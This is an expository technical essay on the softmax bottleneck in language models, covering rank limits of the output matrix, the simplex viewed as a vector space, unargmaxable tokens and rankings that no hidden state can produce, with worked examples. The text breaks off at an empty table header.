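# The softmax bottleneck and the geometry of language model output distributions

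## From hidden state to next-token probabilities

The softmax bottleneck is a limit on the probability distributions that a neural language model can produce. The model generates text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all of the computation runs on vectors of a few thousand numbers. At the very end, a single matrix maps the last vector to scores for perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 candidate tokens. This final step cannot produce most of the possible distributions over that many tokens, whatever the rest of the network computes.

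*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) named the limit and argued that it makes language models too inflexible for natural language. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues) later attributed some of the errors in randomly sampled text to the bottleneck. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used it to infer design details that the provider of a commercial model keeps secret.

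### The output layer

Tokens are pieces of text, such as whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can output, and v is the length of that list. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Most newer vocabularies are longer, because a longer list represents the same text in fewer tokens. A longer list also requires a larger table of parameters, though Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solar Open Technical Report*, consider the added parameters negligible in models of more than 100 billion parameters.

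The network, a transformer in most current models, turns the text read so far (the context) into a hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, where d is the hidden size. The unembedding matrix W, also called the softmax matrix, the LM head or the output embedding, has one row of d numbers for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model takes the dot product of h with that token's row, multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding the results. This score is the token's logit, and the product Wh is the vector of all v logits.

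Logits may be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them sum to one, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero, even where the language seems to rule it out. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of "ate" after "I went to the".

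A hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 are typical, and Olmo 3 7B, an open model, comes very close to both. The GPT-2 sizes in the table are for the smallest version and come from the walk-through in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The sizes for Olmo, gpt-oss and Qwen come from *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026), and the last row comes from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card.

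| Model | Vocabulary size v | Hidden size d | v divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 50,257 | 768 | 65 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100,278 | 4,096 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 248,320 | 2,560 | 97 |
| Kimi K3 | about 160,000 | 7,168 | 22 |

The vocabulary figures count rows of W, some of which are padding. For example, Park and colleagues count 200,019 tokens in the gpt-oss tokenizer, about a thousand fewer than the number of rows in the model's W. With or without the padding, v is at least twenty times d.

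Software usually stores the logarithm of each probability, the log-probability or logprob, because the probabilities of unlikely tokens are inconveniently small. Taking (natural) logarithms of the softmax formula gives

log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

so a log-probability is just the logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that context. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities therefore equals the difference between their logits.

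Training adjusts W and the rest of the network to make the cross-entropy small. If p\* is the true distribution of the next token and p is the model's, the cross-entropy is −Σᵢ p\*ᵢ log pᵢ. If the model can produce p\*, the cross-entropy is lowest when p equals p\*. We can't observe p\* directly, because a training text contains only the token that came next at each position. The loss at that position is minus the log of the model's probability for that token, and the average of these losses over a large amount of text approximates the cross-entropy. It is not very clear what a "true" distribution means for a natural language. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge this and use the distribution from which internet text is implicitly drawn as a workable stand-in.

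### Shared shifts and rank

Adding the same number c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential and their sum are multiplied by exp(c), which cancels. For example, the logits (1, 2, 3) and (101, 102, 103) give identical probabilities. Programmers routinely rely on this to avoid computing numbers like exp(1000), which is too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The formula in *What Is the Softmax Function?* (2021) subtracts the largest logit from every logit before taking any exponential. Yang and colleagues also prove the converse, that any logits yielding a given distribution must equal its log-probabilities plus some constant.

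The rows of W can also be shifted without changing the probabilities. Subtracting a fixed vector a from every row subtracts the same number, the dot product of a and h, from every logit. Kadav and colleagues used this to compress output layers. They shifted the rows of several open models' matrices and checked that the distributions matched the originals to within a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) of about 10⁻⁹. Then they rounded the weights to four bits. Rounding errors depend on the actual weights, so the rounded matrices no longer gave the same distributions. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the divergence from the original was 1.23 without a shift and 0.351 with a well-chosen one.

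The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. It is also the number of independent directions the matrix's outputs can take. The matrix with rows (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) has rank 1 because its second column is twice its first. Multiplying it by any pair of numbers gives a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so its outputs all lie on one line in three-dimensional space. The matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has rank 2, and its outputs fill the plane on which the third number is the sum of the other two. No matrix with three rows and two columns can have rank 3. In general, a matrix with v rows and d columns has rank at most d, and this limit gives rise to the softmax bottleneck.

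### A model with three tokens

Finlayson and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a model small enough to work through by hand. It has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden size of one, so h and each row of W are single numbers. The rows of W are 0.55 for token 1, 0.71 for token 2 and 0.29 for token 3.

At h = 1 the logits are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. Their exponentials are 1.733, 2.034 and 1.336, which sum to 5.104. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.340, 0.399 and 0.262.

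| h | Logits | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −2.75, −3.55, −1.45 | 0.195 | 0.088 | 0.717 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.55, 0.71, 0.29 | 0.340 | 0.399 | 0.262 |
| 5 | 2.75, 3.55, 1.45 | 0.286 | 0.636 | 0.078 |

The distributions over three tokens form a triangle, which is a two-dimensional simplex. At each corner one token has probability 1, and the centre is the uniform distribution. As h increases from very negative to very positive, the model's output moves along a single curve from near the corner for token 3, through the centre, to near the corner for token 2. Along this curve, the probability of token 1 never exceeds about 0.340.

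The equation of the curve is easy to find. Since differences of log-probabilities are differences of logits, log p₂ − log p₁ = 0.16h and log p₁ − log p₃ = 0.26h. Eliminating h leaves

13 log p₂ + 8 log p₃ = 21 log p₁

The model can produce all and only the distributions inside the triangle that satisfy this equation. These form a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional triangle, so nearly all distributions in the triangle are impossible for the model to produce.

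Suppose that in some context the true probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The model cannot produce this distribution, because the equation makes all three probabilities equal whenever p₂ and p₃ are equal. Training can at best reach the point on the curve with the lowest cross-entropy, which is at h ≈ −0.22, where the probabilities are 0.331, 0.319 and 0.350. The cross-entropy there is 1.098, compared with 1.055 for a perfect prediction and 1.099 for a uniform guess, so using the context barely improves the prediction. A larger or better network in front of W would not help as long as W stays the same, because it could only change h.

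### Why the curve counts as a straight line

The curve bends when plotted, but it is a straight line through the origin in an arithmetic of distributions that goes back to the statistician John Aitchison. His concern in 1982 was data made up of proportions, such as the shares of different minerals in a rock.

*Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (2026) gives the operations for adding and scaling distributions. Adding two distributions, which statisticians call perturbation, means multiplying them component by component and dividing by the total so that the result sums to one. Scaling a distribution by a number a, which they call powering, means raising each component to the power a and again dividing by the total. The uniform distribution acts as zero, since adding it changes nothing.

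The toy model shows how adding or scaling hidden states changes the output distribution. Multiplying the distributions at h = 5 and h = −5 component by component gives three products of about 0.056, which normalise to the uniform distribution. This is the model's output at h = 0, the sum of the two hidden states. Similarly, raising each probability at h = 1 to the fifth power and normalising gives the distribution at h = 5.

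These are instances of the general fact that softmax is a linear map. A map is linear if adding or scaling before applying it gives the same result as doing so afterwards. Finlayson's *The Softmax Function is Linear* proves this in a few lines. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so adding two logit vectors and then applying softmax amounts to multiplying the two distributions and normalising, which is Aitchison's addition. Likewise, exp(λu) is exp(u) raised to the power λ, so scaling the logits by λ amounts to raising the probabilities to the power λ and normalising, which is Aitchison's scaling. Most of the Twitter followers Finlayson polled thought softmax was not linear, which is correct under the ordinary addition of probabilities.

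Aitchison's operations are a natural choice, which matters because many functions become linear under a suitable definition of "addition". Leinster (2016), in *How the Simplex is a Vector Space*, obtains the operations by using the exponential to carry ordinary addition over from the real numbers, and his construction explains why they are natural. It treats two vectors of v real numbers as equivalent if they differ by the same constant in every component. Softmax maps equivalent vectors to the same distribution, and each equivalence class corresponds to exactly one distribution without zeros. The classes add and scale as vectors do, and Aitchison's operations are this addition and scaling expressed in probabilities. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) makes the same identification and treats its ingredients as well known. The equivalence removes one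 dimension, so these distributions over v tokens form a space of v − 1 dimensions.

In this geometry, lines through the origin appear as curves through the centre of the triangle. Leinster sketches twelve of them, most of which curl into the corners at their ends. The toy model's curve is also a line through the origin. Many interfaces let the user make the text more or less random by setting a sampling temperature T, which divides all logits. This is the same as powering by 1/T, so it moves the distribution along its own line through the origin.

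Despite its name, the softmax bottleneck comes from the linear map W, as Finlayson and colleagues note in a footnote. Softmax carries the restriction over unchanged from logits to probabilities.

### The centred log-ratio and the output space

Multiplying and normalising distributions is awkward in practice, and there is a simple way back to ordinary vectors. The centred log-ratio, or clr, of a distribution is each log-probability minus the mean log-probability:

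clr(p)ᵢ = log pᵢ − (1/v) Σⱼ log pⱼ

The resulting v numbers sum to zero, and applying softmax to them returns the original distribution. The clr also turns Aitchison's addition and scaling into ordinary vector addition and scalar multiplication.

At h = 1 the toy model's log-probabilities are −1.080, −0.920 and −1.340. Their mean is −1.113, so the clr is (0.033, 0.193, −0.227). At h = 5 the clr is five times as large, (0.167, 0.967, −1.133), and at h = −5 it has the same values as at h = 5 with the signs reversed. Because the clr scales with h, the curve becomes a straight line in clr coordinates.

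The same holds for a model of any size. Subtracting the mean log-probability from the log-probabilities gives the same vector as subtracting the mean logit from the logits, because every token's log-probability differs from its logit by the same constant. The clr of a model's output is therefore W̄h, where W̄ is the unembedding matrix with its average row subtracted from every row. The model's output space is the set of vectors W̄h for all possible vectors h of d numbers. Finlayson and colleagues call this set the model's image, and also use the word for the corresponding sets of logits and probabilities. The dimension of the output space is the rank of W̄, which is at most d. For Olmo 3 7B, this is at most 4,096 dimensions out of 100,277, or about 4 per cent.

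The dimension of the output space can be smaller than the rank of W. In a three-token model whose rows are all equal to 1, W has rank 1, yet every h gives the uniform distribution, so the output space is a single point. Usually the two are equal. Anyone with the log-probabilities can compute the clr without access to W or h, which is why outsiders can hope to estimate the hidden size of a closed model.

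The definition admits every vector h, but a trained network may only produce some of them, so the distributions that occur in use can be a much smaller set. The definition also assumes that nothing comes between W and the softmax. Gemma 4, one of the models that Kadav and colleagues compressed, breaks that assumption by passing each logit through a tanh function that caps its size. The capped logits still form a set of at most d dimensions, but that set may be curved, in which case the linear algebra holds exactly only for the logits before the cap.

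## The rank theorem and what it rules out

A model with a hidden size of one can produce any single distribution without zeros if the one column of W contains the log-probabilities and h is 1. The toy model could not produce (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) because its W was already fixed. Training can set W to any values, but all contexts must share the same W. The theorem of Yang and colleagues describes the consequences of this sharing.

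### Language modelling as matrix factorisation

Yang and colleagues start from a finite list of n contexts, each with a true distribution for the next token. They put the true log-probabilities into a matrix A, with one row per context and one column per token. The model's hidden states for these contexts form the rows of an n-by-d matrix H. The product HWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, is the n-by-v matrix of the model's logits.

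These logits need not equal A, because each context allows a constant shift of its own. The model therefore predicts every context correctly if and only if

HWᵀ = A + c1ᵀ

for some column c of n constants, where 1ᵀ is a row of v ones. This turns language modelling into a matrix factorisation problem, in which training looks for two thin matrices whose product is A, up to one free constant per row.

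A product of an n-by-d matrix and a d-by-v matrix has rank at most d, so an exact match requires some choice of constants for which A + c1ᵀ has rank d or less. The constants help very little here. The matrix c1ᵀ has rank at most one, and adding it to A can lower the rank by at most one. This gives the theorem:

If d < rank(A) − 1, the model's distribution differs from the true one in at least one context.

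Nothing in the argument depends on how the network computes H, so more layers or more training data cannot remove the mismatch.

Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. If the network is flexible enough to assign any hidden state to any context, an exact match exists whenever d is at least the smallest rank that A + c1ᵀ can have. This smallest rank, and therefore the hidden size needed for an exact match, is the rank of A after its rows are centred, as in the centred log-ratio. Centring the rows is one way of choosing c, and no other choice gives a lower rank, because centring A + c1ᵀ always returns the same matrix and centring never raises the rank.

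Restricting the theorem to finitely many contexts does not weaken it, since it applies to any finite subset of an infinite language. The theorem is not specific to language either. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) points out that the issue arises for any model that outputs probabilities over a large vocabulary. With a small vocabulary, the theorem rules out nothing. Yang and colleagues trained some models to predict single characters in text containing only letters and spaces. With 27 possible outputs, the centred A has rank at most 26, far below their hidden sizes of several hundred.

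A hidden size of v − 1 always suffices, but for Olmo 3 7B, W would then need about 10 billion entries, more than the whole model's current parameter count. Yang and colleagues also expected so many parameters to cause overfitting, and reported that the well-tuned models of 2017 gained nothing from hidden sizes beyond several hundred.

### The rank of a model's own log-probabilities

A related bound applies to the model's outputs, whatever the true distribution may be. Let P be the n-by-v matrix of the model's probabilities. Since each log-probability is a logit minus a number shared by the whole row,

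log P = HWᵀ − z1ᵀ

where zᵢ is the logarithm of the sum of exponentials for context i. The first term has rank at most d. The second has rank at most one, because every row is a multiple of 1ᵀ. The rank of a difference is at most the sum of the two ranks, so log P has rank at most d + 1.

Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) prove the same result geometrically in *Sigsoftmax*. Every vector of log-probabilities is a weighted sum of the d columns of W and the vector of ones, so these vectors all lie in a space of d + 1 dimensions. The extra dimension holds only the normalising constant, which centring removes. If the vector of ones is already a weighted sum of W's columns, the space has only d dimensions. Some models add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's logit, which can add one more dimension.

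Trained networks obey the bound despite rounding errors. To measure a matrix's rank, researchers compute its singular values. A matrix splits into rank-one pieces at right angles to one another, and the singular values are the sizes of these pieces in decreasing order. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, or in practice above the expected rounding error. Kanai and colleagues measured the rank for recurrent networks with 400 hidden units and a bias, for which the bound is 402. The rank was 402 both for 82,430 vectors of log-probabilities on newspaper text with a vocabulary of 10,000 and for 245,570 vectors on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 33,278. Finlayson and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, which has a hidden size of 1,600, on up to 10,000 contexts, and the rank stopped growing at about 1,600.

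### A language that repeats its last token

The theorem can require a very large hidden size for a very simple language. Suppose the next token repeats the last one with probability 0.8 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.2 evenly. Only the last token matters, so there are v different contexts.

With three tokens, each row of A contains log 0.8 = −0.223 once and log 0.1 = −2.303 twice. Centring turns these entries into 1.386 and −0.693:

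| Last token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 2 | −0.693 | 1.386 | −0.693 |
| 3 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 1.386 |

A has rank 3, but the centred matrix has rank 2, because its three columns sum to zero and any two of them are independent. An exact match therefore needs d = 2. To construct one, let the rows of W be the corners of an equilateral triangle, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), and let the hidden state be 1.386 times the row of the last token. The last token's logit is then 1.386 and the other two are −0.693. Their exponentials are 4, 0.5 and 0.5, which normalise to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

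With d = 1, the three rows of W are single numbers. The logit of the token with the middle number can never exceed both of the others, so that token's probability is at most one half, even in the context where it should be 0.8.

The first two rows of the example also show why the exact condition involves the centred matrix. Alone, they give A rank 2, which is d + 1 when d = 1, but d = 1 still fails because the centred rows are also independent. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) states that an exact match exists if and only if the log-probability matrix has rank at most d + 1. The "only if" half is correct, but this case contradicts the "if" half.

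If a language with v tokens repeats the previous token with probability 0.8 and chooses uniformly among the others the rest of the time, each other token has probability 0.2/(v − 1). Adding a constant to all the logits for a context doesn't change the probabilities, so we can set the logits of these other tokens to zero. The resulting matrix has b = log(4(v − 1)) on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Centring subtracts b/v from every entry, which makes the columns sum to the zero vector but creates no other linear dependence among them. The rank is therefore v − 1, so a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs a hidden size of 99,999 to represent this language exactly. No language over the same vocabulary needs a larger hidden size, even though this one can be described in a single sentence.

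### The size of the error

The theorem guarantees a mismatch in some context, but it doesn't give its size. Finlayson and colleagues take a lower bound from the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, a standard result on approximating a matrix by one of lower rank. The best approximation of rank k keeps the k largest pieces of the matrix and drops the rest. Since the model's log-probabilities A′ have rank at most d + 1,

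Σ (A − A′)² ≥ σ²₍d+2₎ + σ²₍d+3₎ + … + σ²₍v₎

where the sum on the left runs over all contexts and tokens, and the σ's are the singular values of A. If they fall off quickly, the bound is close to zero even when A has the highest possible rank.

This bound applies to squared errors in log-probabilities, whereas training minimises cross-entropy. Cross-entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's true probability, while the squared error weights all tokens equally. If a token has a true probability of one in a billion and the model gives it one in a million, the log-probability is off by 6.9. This adds 48 to the squared error but changes the cross-entropy by only about a millionth. Halving the probability of a token that should have 0.5 adds just 0.48 to the squared error but raises that token's term in the cross-entropy by 0.35. The squared error also counts every context once,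 whereas training counts each context as often as it occurs.

The repeating language shows how much the two measures can differ. With v = 100,000 and d = 4,096, b is about 12.9. Error here is the squared difference between centred log-ratios. The model's centred matrix has rank at most d, and the same theorem applies to it. All 99,999 nonzero singular values of the true matrix equal b, so dropping any one of them adds the same error.

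One model with the smallest possible squared error treats all contexts alike. It raises the repeated token's logit above the others by about 0.53 instead of the correct 12.9, which gives that token a probability of about 0.00002. No other model that minimises the squared error has a noticeably lower average cross-entropy.

A much better model makes each row of W a random vector of length 1 with 4,096 components. Any two such vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product typically about 0.016 in size. If the hidden state is b times the last token's row, that token's logit is exactly b, and the other logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. This scatter adds up to a large squared error over 100,000 tokens and typically makes each of the other probabilities wrong by about 20 per cent, but the repeated token's probability is almost exactly right.

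| Model | Squared error per context | Probability of repeated token | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, d = 99,999 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.803 |
| Random rows, d = 4,096 | about 4,060 | 0.797 | 2.807 |
| Smallest squared error, d = 4,096 | 160 | 0.00002 | 11.09 |
| Uniform guess | 166 | 0.00001 | 11.51 |

The model with random rows has about 25 times the smallest possible squared error, but its cross-entropy is within 0.004 of perfect. With a hidden size of 400, the same construction is within about 0.045. So although the theorem rules out an exact match at any hidden size below 99,999, a model with a small fraction of that size can be nearly perfect in cross-entropy, the measure that training uses. The construction shows that a good W exists, but not that training would find it. Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer makes finding one difficult.

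In the three-token language with d = 1, by contrast, the shortage of dimensions does force an error. For any choice of W, the model assigns a probability of at most 0.5 where 0.8 is correct in at least one of the three contexts. The theorem applies to both cases and doesn't distinguish between them.

### Whether natural language has high rank

To apply the theorem to real models, we need to know that A has high rank for natural language. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but say this is difficult, if not impossible, to prove because nobody has access to the true distribution. They give three reasons for believing it.

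The first is that natural language depends heavily on context. After "north", the words "korea" and "korean" are likely in a news article on international politics and unlikely in a textbook on American domestic history. This is true, but this dependence does not require high rank. The toy model has one dimension and produces infinitely many distributions, and a single direction could raise the probabilities of "korea" and "korean" together whenever the subject is international politics. High rank requires contexts to differ in many independent ways, and examples like this don't show how many such ways there are.

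Their second reason is that a low rank would mean that people could build all meanings by adding and subtracting a few hundred basic ones, and they know of no concept in linguistics or cognitive science that corresponds to such a basis. I find this rather weak, since the directions in such a basis need not be ones that linguists would recognise or name.

Hidden sizes have also grown since 2017, when they were in the hundreds, and the same argument would now have to rule out a basis of 4,096 or 7,168 directions.

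The third reason is that the mixture of softmaxes, a higher-rank output layer introduced in "Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck", predicted text better than an ordinary softmax layer. This result shows how the models performed after training, and the improvement could have causes other than rank.

Rank is also very sensitive to small changes. Suppose a model with d = 2 matches a language exactly, and every true log-probability then changes by a random amount of about a millionth. With at least v − 1 contexts, the centred A now almost certainly has rank v − 1, so the theorem rules out an exact match for any smaller d. The old model is still right to within about a millionth. Natural language almost certainly has high rank in this strict sense, but that alone implies nothing about the loss. The hypothesis matters for real models only if the part of A that d dimensions cannot capture substantially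 affects the cross-entropy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work for the moderate claim that the bottleneck partly limits expressivity in practice.

### Zeros and single observations

Yang and colleagues assume that every true probability is above zero, to allow for errors and flexibility in language. Without this assumption, A contains entries of minus infinity and has no rank in the ordinary sense. Finlayson and colleagues note that any finite estimate of such an entry has an infinite error, so the squared-error bound fails too. Replacing the zeros with a tiny positive number makes the results depend on the number chosen. The logarithm of 10⁻⁶ is −13.8 and that of 10⁻¹² is −27.6, so switching from the first to the second quadruples the squares of these entries, although no reader could notice the difference in the language.

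Godey and Artzi found that nearly all contexts in samples of web text occur only once. Counting the tokens that follow such a context gives one token a probability of 1 and all the others 0, which is usually a poor estimate of the true distribution.

Softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so a model of any hidden size cannot exactly match a distribution that contains zeros. Zeros can make a close match easier, though. Godey and Artzi consider a language in which every text repeats a single token throughout. Two dimensions are enough to bring the loss as close to zero as desired. If the rows of W are evenly spaced points on a circle and the hidden state is a large multiple of the last token's row, that token has the largest logit, and its probability approaches 1 as the multiple grows. The same arrangement works badly when the repeated token should have a probability of 0.8,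 because its two neighbours on the circle receive nearly all of the remaining 0.2.

Cross-entropy avoids the problem with zeros, since a token with a true probability of zero adds nothing to the sum. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses it to test the high-rank hypothesis on observed distributions. The test fits a logit matrix of rank 2,560, the hidden size of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, directly to the distributions for a sample of contexts. No network has to compute the hidden states, so the fit shows how much error the rank limit alone causes. The low-rank matrix fit the sample well and did better than the trained model, so the rank limit cannot explain all of the model's error on these contexts.

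The low-rank structure may not persist in larger samples, and the paper leaves this question open. The rank of A is at most the number of contexts, so any sample of 2,560 contexts or fewer fits within 2,560 dimensions, and each further context can add a new direction. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports low-rank structure in logits over sequences of tokens, found without inspecting any weights. Those logits come from trained models, so they are only indirect evidence about the rank of the language itself.

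## Which tokens can come first, and which can be likely together

The toy model of the first section has weights 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29 for tokens 1, 2 and 3. Token 2 has the largest logit whenever h is positive, and token 3 has the largest whenever h is negative. At h = 0 all three tie, so token 1 is never the most likely token on its own. Greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely token, would therefore never output token 1, except perhaps at the tie. Random sampling could still produce it, since its probability can reach about 0.34.

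Token 1 can never be the single most likely token because its weight, 0.55, lies between the other two, 0.71 and 0.29. Since 0.55 = (13/21)(0.71) + (8/21)(0.29), token 1's logit is the same weighted average of the other two logits at every h, so it never exceeds the larger of the two.

### Rows inside the convex hull

The argument holds in any number of dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those corners. If a token's row of W lies in the convex hull of the other rows, its logit is a weighted average of theirs for every h, so some other token always scores at least as high. David Demeter and colleagues identified this weakness in language models in 2020. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev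 and Lopez, 2022) calls such tokens unargmaxable, after "argmax", the operation that returns the position of the largest number in a list.

The converse also holds. If a token's row lies outside the hull of the others, a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates it from all of them. A hidden state perpendicular to this boundary and pointing towards the token's side gives that token the largest logit.

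An unargmaxable token can never have a probability above one half, because some other token is always at least as likely. The limit is often lower. Suppose three tokens have rows at the corners of an equilateral triangle around the origin, as in the repeating language of the previous section, and a fourth token has the row (0, 0). The fourth logit is the average of the other three, so the fourth probability is the geometric mean of the other three probabilities. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so the fourth token's probability is at most 1/4, even in a context where it is the only sensible continuation. If a token's row is the equally weighted average of m others, the same reasoning limits its probability to 1/(m + 1).

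Two dimensions are enough to let every token in a vocabulary of any size come first, as with the circle of rows in the previous section, so a small hidden size doesn't by itself prevent a token from coming first. If all rows are different and have the same length, each token comes first when h equals its row, because a vector's dot product with itself is larger than its dot product with any other vector of the same length. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) uses a similar lemma to construct an output layer by hand. The lemma gives each token a logit vector in which that token alone has the largest logit, and all of these vectors lie in a two-dimensional subspace. Tokens with rows near the middle of the cloud are at risk of never coming first, and whether a model has tokens that can't come first depends on the W that training produced.

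### Tests on trained models

Demeter and colleagues found unargmaxable tokens in small recurrent language models, and the effect began to fade as they raised the hidden size to 200. Their approximate test found only 68 per cent of the affected tokens in a ten-dimensional comparison with an exact method, and it did not handle models that add a bias to each logit.

Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test that includes the bias. Token t can come first if some h satisfies

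(wᵢ − wₜ)·h + (bᵢ − bₜ) < 0 for every other token i

where wᵢ is the row of token i and bᵢ its bias. These are v − 1 linear inequalities, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

The bias can let a token inside the hull come first. If token 1 of the toy model had a bias of 0.1, it would come first, but only for h between about −0.38 and 0.63. In other models, such a bounded region may lie far from the origin, at values of h that the network never produces. Grivas and colleagues therefore restricted each component of h to values between −100 and 100.

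Linear programming was too slow to run on whole vocabularies, so a faster search was run first. The search starts with h equal to the token's own row. If another token has the highest logit there, the search reflects h across the surface on which the two tokens tie, which reverses their order. Suppose the token's row is (1, 0) and a rival's is (2, 1), with no biases. At h = (1, 0) the logits are 1 and 2, so the rival's is higher. The reflection moves h to (0, −1), where the logits are 0 and −1. If a third token has the highest logit at the new point, the search reflects again, for up to 2,500 steps. Linear programming then gives an exact answer for the tokens that the search could not bring to the top.

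None of the seven language models they checked had an unargmaxable token. These included GPT-2 and BERT (a model that fills in missing words), and the fast search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Among 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, and all 13 came from one collection:

| Translation models | Hidden size | Checked | With unargmaxable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 512 | 32 | 13 |
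| FAIR | 1,024 | 4 | 0 |
| Edinburgh | 500 or 512 | 82 | 0 |
| Bergamot | 256, 512 or 1,024 | 25 | 0 |

The affected models had 427 different unargmaxable tokens between them. Most were single characters, and many of the rest came from badly encoded text. Only two were recognisable word stems: most of a capitalised Russian word for "preliminary", which the tokenizer rarely split this way, and "erecti", which came from misspellings and rare word forms in clinical text. Grivas and colleagues expect no noticeable effect on translation quality, because a model can spell the same words with other tokens. They did not measure the effect directly, and they note that translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences at once, instead of greedy decoding.

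A comparison with random matrices makes the problem's rarity less surprising. With 10,000 tokens and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, Grivas and colleagues expect no unargmaxable tokens once the hidden size d exceeds about 30. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. When h equals a token's own row, that token's logit grows in proportion to d, while the other logits scatter around zero with a spread proportional to √d. The largest of 10,000 such logits is typically about four standard deviations above zero, so the token ranks first once √d is somewhat above four. The required d grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so even with 200,000 tokens, a random matrix with a few dozen columns would usually let every token rank first.

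Trained matrices aren't random, though. In some translation models, the search took thousands of steps for certain tokens, mostly infrequent ones, even though the hidden sizes were far above 30. Three Edinburgh models for Chinese to English differed only in their random starting weights, but 8, 3 and 366 of their tokens required the exact test. Small models trained to imitate larger ones were easier to check than the larger ones, even with a quarter of the dimensions. Grivas and colleagues suspect that when the region where a token wins is hard for their search to find, it is also hard for gradient descent to reach. Their experiments don't settle whether this is true, but if it is, some tokens may rarely come first in practice even though they can in theory.

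### Rankings that no hidden state can produce

The top token is only the beginning of a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and most rankings are out of reach. The toy model can produce the order 2, 1, 3 and its reverse, but none of the other four orders of three tokens. With four tokens and two dimensions, 12 of the 24 possible orders are available. Grivas and colleagues cite an old result by the information theorist Thomas Cover that this number depends only on the number of tokens, the hidden size and whether there is a bias. Changing the weights changes which rankings the model can produce, but not how many. (This excludes special arrangements, such as rows that lie on one line.)

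Four tokens in a plane can be arranged in two kinds of ways. If one token's row lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, that token can never come first. It can never come last either, since reversing h reverses the ranking. It must be second or third, with the other three in any order, which gives the 12 rankings. If the rows are instead the corners of a quadrilateral, each token can come first, but tokens at opposite corners can never take the top two places. The diagonals cross at a point that is a weighted average of each pair of opposite corners, so the logit at that point must lie between the logits of each pair. This would be impossible if both tokens of one pair scored higher than both tokens of the other.

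A W that lets every token rank first for some hidden state can still prevent particular tokens from being likely together. This matters more for language than unargmaxable tokens do, because a context often allows several quite different continuations.

### King, woman, queen and man

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from earlier work by Haw-Shiuan Chang and Andrew McCallum. A sentence has mentioned a king and a woman, and a jester is about to choose one of them. The next word should be "king" or "woman", with similar probabilities. The natural choice of hidden state is close to the average of the two words' rows.

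Trained models give words with similar meanings similar rows, and differences in meaning often correspond to roughly constant differences between rows. The step from "king" to "queen" resembles the step from "man" to "woman", so the four rows form a parallelogram:

w(king) + w(woman) = w(queen) + w(man)

Taking the dot product with h turns this into an equation between logits. The log-probabilities satisfy the same equation, because the normalising constant appears twice on each side, and therefore

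p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

If "king" and "woman" both have probability p, the product on the right is p². Two positive numbers with product p² add up to at least 2p, so the four probabilities sum to at least 4p. That sum can't exceed 1, so p is at most 0.25.

The equation makes royalty and sex independent. The model can set how likely the next word is to be royal and how likely it is to be male, and these two probabilities determine how the four words share their probability. But in the jester's sentence the two properties are linked, because the next word is royal exactly when it is male. The table gives the distributions with the lowest cross-entropy under the independence restriction, assuming all other tokens have negligible probability.

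| Word | Evenly split: true | Evenly split: best possible | Uneven: true | Uneven: best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
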